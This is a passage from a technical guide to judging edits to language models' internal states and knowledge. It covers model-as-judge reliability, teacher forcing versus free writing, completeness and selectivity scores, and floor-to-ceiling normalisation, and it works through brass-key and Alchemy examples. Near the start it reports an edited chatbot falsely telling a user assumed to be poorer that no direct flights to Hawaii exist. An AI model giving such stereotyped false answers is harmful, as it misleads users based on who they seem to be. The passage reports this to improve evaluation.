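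This test shows that the two edits changed the replies in recognizably different directions, but not whether either reply was appropriate or which one had moved away from the chatbot's usual answer. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the unedited chatbot suggested direct and connecting flights. After an edit toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. The edit could reasonably lead the chatbot to suggest a cheaper itinerary, but whether a flight exists doesn't depend on who is asking. A rater who only had to match replies to users might find the false claim helpful, because it makes the reply look more like one for a poorer traveler.

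In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) edited four language models to bring up one of ten topics, such as coffee or yoga, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. They counted an edit as successful if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the output. Separately, they had a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights score the output's coherence, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. All the editing methods gave a worse combination of success and coherence than asking an unedited model to discuss the topic.

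Neither score measures whether a described situation makes sense. In one output about wildlife, the coolest animal sighting was a yoga class in a tree. This output counted as a success and received a coherence score of 6. Another output broke down into repeating the word "initially" but scored 5, the same as a readable passage about feeling at peace on a beach or in a yoga studio.

Bhalla and colleagues checked the coherence scores against ratings from people, who rated 100 outputs from each model without knowing the rater model's scores. The correlations ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2's outputs to 0.94 for Llama 3's. (The squared correlations in the same table don't match these. For GPT-2, the table gives 0.67, but 0.71 squared is 0.50.) The high correlation for Llama 3 is reassuring because the rater belonged to the same family of models. But a correlation measures only whether scores rise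 and fall together, so it would stay the same if the rater gave every output from its own family an extra point.

The choice of measure matters in later studies too. *ScEdit* (2025) compared automatic scores of edited models' outputs with scores from three researchers experienced in knowledge editing. The correlation between rankings was 0.72, but alpha was 0.43. The automatic scores may have put the outputs in roughly the same order as the researchers did but at different points on the seven-point scale. Such scores may be good enough to compare two editing methods, but not to decide whether either one is acceptable. Agreement among the three researchers was 0.45, so the automatic scores agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another.

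*TECCI* (2026) found a similar pattern in judgments of image edits. The model's scores were distributed quite differently from people's, and its agreement with people was moderate, not far below people's modest agreement with one another. Its ratings improved when it had to analyze the image step by step before choosing a number. A model judging text could similarly be asked to quote the relevant sentence before giving a rating.

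In Rosati and colleagues' survey, agreement between model and human ratings varied widely with the choice of model and how it was prepared. Llama 2 agreed with people no better than chance, while GPT-4 reached an alpha of 0.34, or 0.49 after seeing eight examples of human ratings. DeBERTaV3, trained on GPT-4's ratings, scored 0.45 without any human ratings in its training data and 0.62 with some. The 0.45 is the safer figure because Rosati and colleagues report 0.62 both for a version tested on ratings it had not seen and for one trained on all of them. Current models may do better, but anyone using one as a judge still has to check its agreement with people.

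### Mistakes that the rater shares

Even a model rater that agrees with people on average will mark an error as correct if it has learned the same wrong expectation that caused it in the edited model. For example, a rater that shared CodeLlama-13B's trouble with the hat in Box 3 would approve an answer that left the hat out.

This could happen at several points in the dashboard experiment. To train their probes, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose attributes, such as age and gender, were known. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play those users, and GPT-4 check the results. GPT-4's guesses matched the assigned labels for 88% of the conversations about age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. GPT-4 later judged the edited replies as well. If all these models associate poorer people with the same stereotype, an edit that makes the chatbot follow that stereotype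 would pass at every stage. The experiment would still show that the edit controls what the chatbot associates with poorer users, but not that the new replies suit real poorer users.

Using a rater from a different company may help, but many models learn from similar text, so they may still share expectations. A better safeguard is to give the rater the completed specification, so that it compares the passage with written answers instead of working out the consequences itself. The judge can also take passages that fit the specification, add one error to each, and see how many the rater finds. These should include errors that a language model is likely to miss because they fit common patterns, such as umbrellas on a street that became wet without rain.

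### A procedure for rating

For the brass key, a judge could proceed as follows:

1. Collect continuations from the edited model, from the unedited model on the same text, and from the unedited model with the new location stated in the prompt. Add a few that a person wrote to fit the specification.
2. Remove all labels and shuffle the passages.
3. Give raters the original text and the specification. Explain that the text still puts the key in the chest, and that the specification takes priority.
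4. For the target fact, each consequence and each unaffected fact, ask whether the passage supports the required answer, contradicts it or leaves it not settled. Have raters mark the sentence that decided the matter.
5. Ask other people to rate fluency, without showing them the specification.
6. Have at least two people rate every passage independently, and calculate kappa for each question before they discuss their disagreements.
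7. If there are too many passages for people to read, use a language model for the rest, but only after comparing it with people on a sample and testing it on the added errors. If it compares two passages at a time, run each pair in both orders, in case it favors whichever comes first.

Hiding the labels doesn't always work, because raters can guess the label of a passage that repeats one word 20 times. That is one reason to have different people rate fluency. Another is that smooth writing might make a rater less likely to notice a contradiction, as may have happened with Hossa.

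For the passage with the open chest, the form might look like this:

| Required answer | Rating | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| The key is in the player's pocket | Supports | "took the brass key from a coat pocket" |
| The player can unlock the door without opening the chest | Not settled | None, since the player may have opened the chest |
| The silver coin is in the chest | Not settled | None |
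| The lid was closed just after the original text | Not settled | "the oak chest stood open" describes a later moment |

The form has no row for which pocket holds the key, because the specification left that open.

A "not settled" option keeps raters from guessing, but if every passage without a contradiction counts as correct, a passage can pass by avoiding the subject, as in the Alchemy experiment. The judge should therefore report how many passages supported, contradicted and did not settle each answer. If most passages never mention the key, a prompt that sends the player to the garden door will provide more evidence than another round of ratings.

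## Turning test results into a verdict

The same edit can pass or fail depending on how the judge collects the model's answers. Suppose a researcher edits a model's world state to put the brass key in the player's pocket, then gives the model "The brass key is in the" to complete, and it assigns "lock" a probability of 0.4, "pocket" 0.3 and "chest" 0.1. The edit passes if the judge only compares "pocket" with "chest," but fails if the judge takes the most likely word. Even if "pocket" were the most likely word, the model might continue with "pocket of a coat inside the oak chest," and the judge would catch that mistake only by letting the model write freely.

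### Comparing candidates and taking the top answer

Comparing two candidates is a lenient test of success, but it can reveal a shift too small to change what the model writes, so it is a good way to check whether an edit has any effect.

Answers of several words cause another problem, because the earlier words can make the later ones likely regardless of what the model represents. After "in the player's," the word "pocket" is likely wherever the model represents the key as being. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Massachusetts," which makes "Institute of Technology" likely whatever the question was. They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 zsRE questions about facts that edits should not change. Another language model judged that only about 33% of its responses agreed with the dataset's answers.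 On the other questions, Llama still predicted 37.6% of the answers' tokens correctly when given the correct tokens before each one.

Researchers call this method teacher forcing. If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model would have begun with "Albert," the test replaces "Albert" with "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next name. The model may then get "Conrad" and "Röntgen" right and score two out of three, although it would not have written the correct answer on its own.

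Requiring an exact top answer can be too strict. Even when the model's response agreed with the dataset, its top choices matched every token of the dataset's wording in only 0.5% of cases. A model that answers "MIT" fails if the answer key contains only the full name.

For facts that should stay the same, Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with itself instead of with an answer key. Their baseline measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions at the end of the question before and after the edit:

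D = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / P′(w))

P(w) is the probability of token w before the edit, P′(w) is its probability afterward, and the sum covers every token. D is zero if the two predictions are identical, and it grows as they become more different. A judge could use D to check that the model still places the silver coin in the chest. But a model that was wrong about the coin before the edit would get a perfect score for staying wrong. D is also unsuitable for testing the edit's consequences, because those predictions are supposed to change.

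A judge can also list the possible answers and make the model choose one. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) offered edited models the old answer, the new answer and, in one version, an option to say they were uncertain. The models chose the new answer much less often than ordinary tests would suggest. One model wrote "DC Universe," as the edit required, but picked its original answer, "New Gods," from the list. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and conclude that such edits have not really changed the model's memory.

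That conclusion may be too strong, because a list that includes the old answer also cues the model to give it. Still, a judge should report both results. The ordinary formats also give different results, as this table for Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows.

| How the researchers scored the new answer | No edit | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens, with teacher forcing | 45.7% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
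| Exact match in the model's own writing | 18.1% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 58.5% |
| Another language model's judgment | 34.0% | 84.4% | 58.9% | 56.6% |

AlphaEdit and RLEdit score almost the same under teacher forcing, but their scores differ by 25.5 points when a language model judges the answers. With UltraEdit, the new answer was on average about 19 times as probable as the old one (a difference of 2.95 in log probability), but the model wrote it exactly in only 58.5% of cases.

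### How much success disappears in free writing

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how far the usual tests of knowledge editing overstate success. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and used edits to correct a model's wrong answers. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%, but six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat under realistic conditions.

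Harder questions explain little of this drop. Across three models, average success also fell from 95.6% under the usual test to 43.8% under the realistic one on the older zsRE dataset, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Yang and colleagues then varied the test conditions separately, using 3,000 of their questions and Llama-3-8B. The table lists their results in order of increasing realism, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

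| Test condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question as in the edit, teacher forcing, matching tokens | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
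| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

For four of the five methods, the largest drop comes in the last row. The usual test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever follows. One edited model correctly gave "April 1st" as the end of April Fools' Day, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Others repeated the right name over and over. The instructions for the language-model judge count a repeated answer as incorrect, so some of these failures reflect poor fluency rather than missing knowledge. The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes.

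Most of these methods change a model's weights, so the percentages don't carry over to state edits. Average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits in a row, but such damage doesn't build up when each state edit lasts for a single run. The scoring mistakes can still occur with any kind of edit. Anyone judging the brass key edit should let the model write until it stops, then record separately whether its first answer is right and whether the rest contradicts it. If the first answer is right but the rest is repetitive, the edit may have changed the representation and also damaged the model's writing.

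Recent papers differ in how they test edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free writing as a core measure. *KLOD* (2026) still uses teacher forcing for its main scores, but also checks free writing on 500 CounterFact cases and reports that its main conclusions hold there. In *HoReN* (2026), models continue from their own words, but the test still fixes the length of the output and gives credit for each matching token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes searching the model's writing for both the new answer and the old one. This reveals when the old answer survives, but a search for "pocket" would also accept "The key is not in the pocket."

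### Completeness, selectivity and their average

Whatever the format of the answers, a judge needs separate scores for what should change and what should stay the same, like RAVEL's Cause and Iso. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) calls these completeness and selectivity. In its example, "The boy with the keys locks the door," the verb has to agree with "boy," so an edit that makes the subject plural should change "locks" to "lock" without changing how the model represents "keys."

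Canby and colleagues measure both scores with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes used to make the edit. A probe gives a probability to each possible value of a property. The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1:

completeness = 1 − distance between the reading after the edit and the intended value

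selectivity = 1 − (distance between the readings before and after the edit) / (largest distance possible)

Completeness uses the probe for the property that the edit targets, and selectivity uses probes for other properties.

Suppose after the brass key edit, a probe gives "pocket" a probability of 0.9 and "chest" 0.1. The intended value is "pocket" with probability 1, so the distance is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9. Another probe measures whether the lid is closed. Its probability for "closed" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, a distance of 0.2. The largest possible fall was 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

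Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use the same scores to test an editing method called HDMI. Like Canby and colleagues, they combine the two with a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

For the brass key, this is 0.82, close to the ordinary average of 0.825. The two averages differ much more when an edit fails on one side. This is how an edit that did nothing could score about 50% on RAVEL. The table gives two real examples.

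| Edit | Target changed | Rest preserved | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| FGSM on one grammar test | 0.976 | 0.050 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| GRACE on QAEdit | 0.012 | 1.000 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| An even result, for comparison | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

FGSM changes activations along a probe's gradient. In tests by Khorasani and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it changed the target property almost completely but disturbed the other property almost as much as possible. In tests by Yang and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-chat, GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged but almost never produced the new answer. GRACE's scores come from the model's answers, while FGSM's come from probes. An ordinary average of the two scores for each method makes both methods look half successful. The harmonic mean is low for both, but it doesn't show whether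 the edit failed to change the target or disturbed something else, so the judge should report both scores along with it.

Canby and colleagues found that stronger edits generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, so comparing two methods at one arbitrary strength can be misleading.

High probe scores don't show that the model's output changed, and the output can also mislead if the edit targets it directly. To replace "is" with "are," HDMI moves the activations in the direction that raises the model's score for "are" relative to "is." A higher score for "are" is then little evidence that the model now represents a plural subject, because the edit was optimized to produce that score. To judge an edit that raised the score for "pocket" in this way, we would need other evidence, such as whether the player can now unlock the garden door.

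A judge can calculate similar scores from the model's answers instead of from probes. Completeness is the share of correct answers among questions whose answers must change, and selectivity is the same share among questions whose answers must stay the same. Open questions don't count toward either score.

### Floors and ceilings

A score of 60% may be excellent if the unedited model gets 10% and no edit could be expected to exceed 65%. It would be poor if the unedited model already got 55% and a perfect edit would get 95%. The floor is the unedited model's score on the same test, and the ceiling is the best score that could be expected of a perfect edit. The edit's share of the gap between them is

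share of gap closed = (edited − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the Alchemy experiment, the edit made the model treat two beakers as empty, although the text it had read emptied only one. The floor is how often the unedited model, after reading the first text, gave instructions that were allowed after both texts. We can approximate the ceiling by how often the model, after reading the second text, gave instructions that were allowed after that text.

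| Model | Floor | Edited | Approximate ceiling | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 20.4% | 57.7% | 87.7% | 37.3 / 67.3 = 55% |
| T5 | 37.9% | 75.4% | 87.2% | 37.5 / 49.3 = 76% |

The last column is calculated from numbers in the paper by Li, Nye and Andreas, which does not report it. The edit raised both scores by about 37 points, but T5 had less room to improve, so the same gain closed a larger share of its gap.

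The proper ceiling would come from running the model on a text that empties both beakers, but the paper's table has no such run. In the runs behind the approximate ceiling, the model has to avoid misusing only one empty beaker, and avoiding two may be harder. If the true ceiling were 80% for both models, the edit would have closed 63% of the gap for BART and 89% for T5.

For free text, the ceiling can come from an unedited model given the new fact or topic in its prompt. Bhalla and colleagues used this comparison when they edited models to discuss topics such as yoga. They note that even prompting may not reach 100% in their test, because the models wrote only 30 tokens and might not have mentioned the topic yet. The edited and prompted runs should therefore have the same length limit.

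The formula becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. With a floor of 80% and a ceiling of 84%, a rise of two points counts as closing half the gap. The formula can also give a negative result if the edit made the answers worse, or a result above 100% if the edit worked better than the text. Such values are worth reporting unchanged, since they may result from a poor choice of floor or ceiling. For unaffected facts, the unedited model usually starts near the ceiling, so reporting how far the score fell is clearer.

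### Finding out why a consequence question failed

Suppose a judge writes 100 short stories like the one about the brass key, each with a locked door and its key in a closed chest. A researcher edits every key into the player's pocket. The judge then asks whether the player can unlock the door without opening the chest. The edited model should answer "yes," but it does so for only 14 stories, compared with 10 before the edit. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

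The answer key may be wrong. For example, the judge may have overlooked a mention in the stories that the lock has rusted solid. To check the key, the judge gives people the stories and the specification of the edit, without the expected answers, and has them answer the question.

If people agree with the expected answers, the model may be unable to draw the inference even from plain text. To check this, the judge runs the unedited model on versions of the stories that say, in several different wordings, that the key is in the player's pocket. The filters in RippleEdits serve a similar purpose.

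The edit may also have failed to change the model's internal world state. The judge can check this with a validation probe that the researcher did not use to make the edit. The judge should also apply the probe at later layers, which can restore the old location from the original text.

The remaining explanation is that the edit changed the representation as intended, but the model doesn't use it to answer this question. The table shows how many of the 100 stories might give each result, depending on the cause.

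| Run | Wrong answer key | Model can't draw the inference | Edit did not take | Representation not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited model answers "yes" | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| People answer "yes" | 4 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Unedited model answers "yes" on the rewritten text | 7 | 16 | 91 | 91 |
| Validation probe reads "pocket" after the edit | 94 | 94 | 12 | 94 |

One more run can confirm the last case. The judge copies all the activations at the edited layer and positions from the run on the rewritten story into the run on the original. If the number of "yes" answers rises to 85, the model uses information from that part of the network, and the edit must then have changed what the probe reads without changing what the model uses. If the number stays near 14, the answer probably depends on activations elsewhere, such as those for the sentence that puts the key in the chest.

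The judge should also ask the edited model where the key is. If it answers "in the player's pocket" for 90 stories but still answers that the player can't unlock the door, the edit changes the stated location but not the reasoning about the door.

Several causes can also combine. Suppose the unedited model answers "yes" for 60 of the 100 rewritten stories, and the edited model does so for 40. The ceiling is 60 instead of 100 because the model has trouble with the inference. With a floor of 10, the edit closes (40 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 60% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and the other 40% needs a different explanation.

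Li, Nye and Andreas acknowledge that their experiment does not show whether a model's wrong outputs come from errors in its representation of the state. When BART still wrote an instruction that used the second beaker after the edit, a validation probe could show whether BART represented the beaker as full or as empty.

### What each result allows the judge to claim

| Result of the brass key test | Claim it supports |
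|---|---|
| The target fact and its consequences change nearly as much as on the rewritten text, and unaffected facts stay the same | The model uses the edited activations as information about where the key is, at least for questions like these |
| The stated location changes but its consequences do not, although the model can infer them from plain text | The edit controls the answer about the location, but has not changed the situation the model reasons from |
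| The consequences change, but so do many unaffected facts | The edited activations influence the answers, perhaps through something other than the key's location |
| A validation probe reads the new location, but no answers change | The edit changed information in the activations, but there is no evidence that the model uses it for these answers |
| Neither the probe's reading nor the answers change | The editing method failed, and whether the model uses the key's location is still unknown |
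| People reject the expected answer, or the unedited model fails on the rewritten text | The question can't support a claim about the edit |

The judge should check the answer key and run the rewritten text for every question before looking at the edited model's answers. A judge who checks only the questions that the edited model failed will remove bad questions that lower the score but keep those that raise it.
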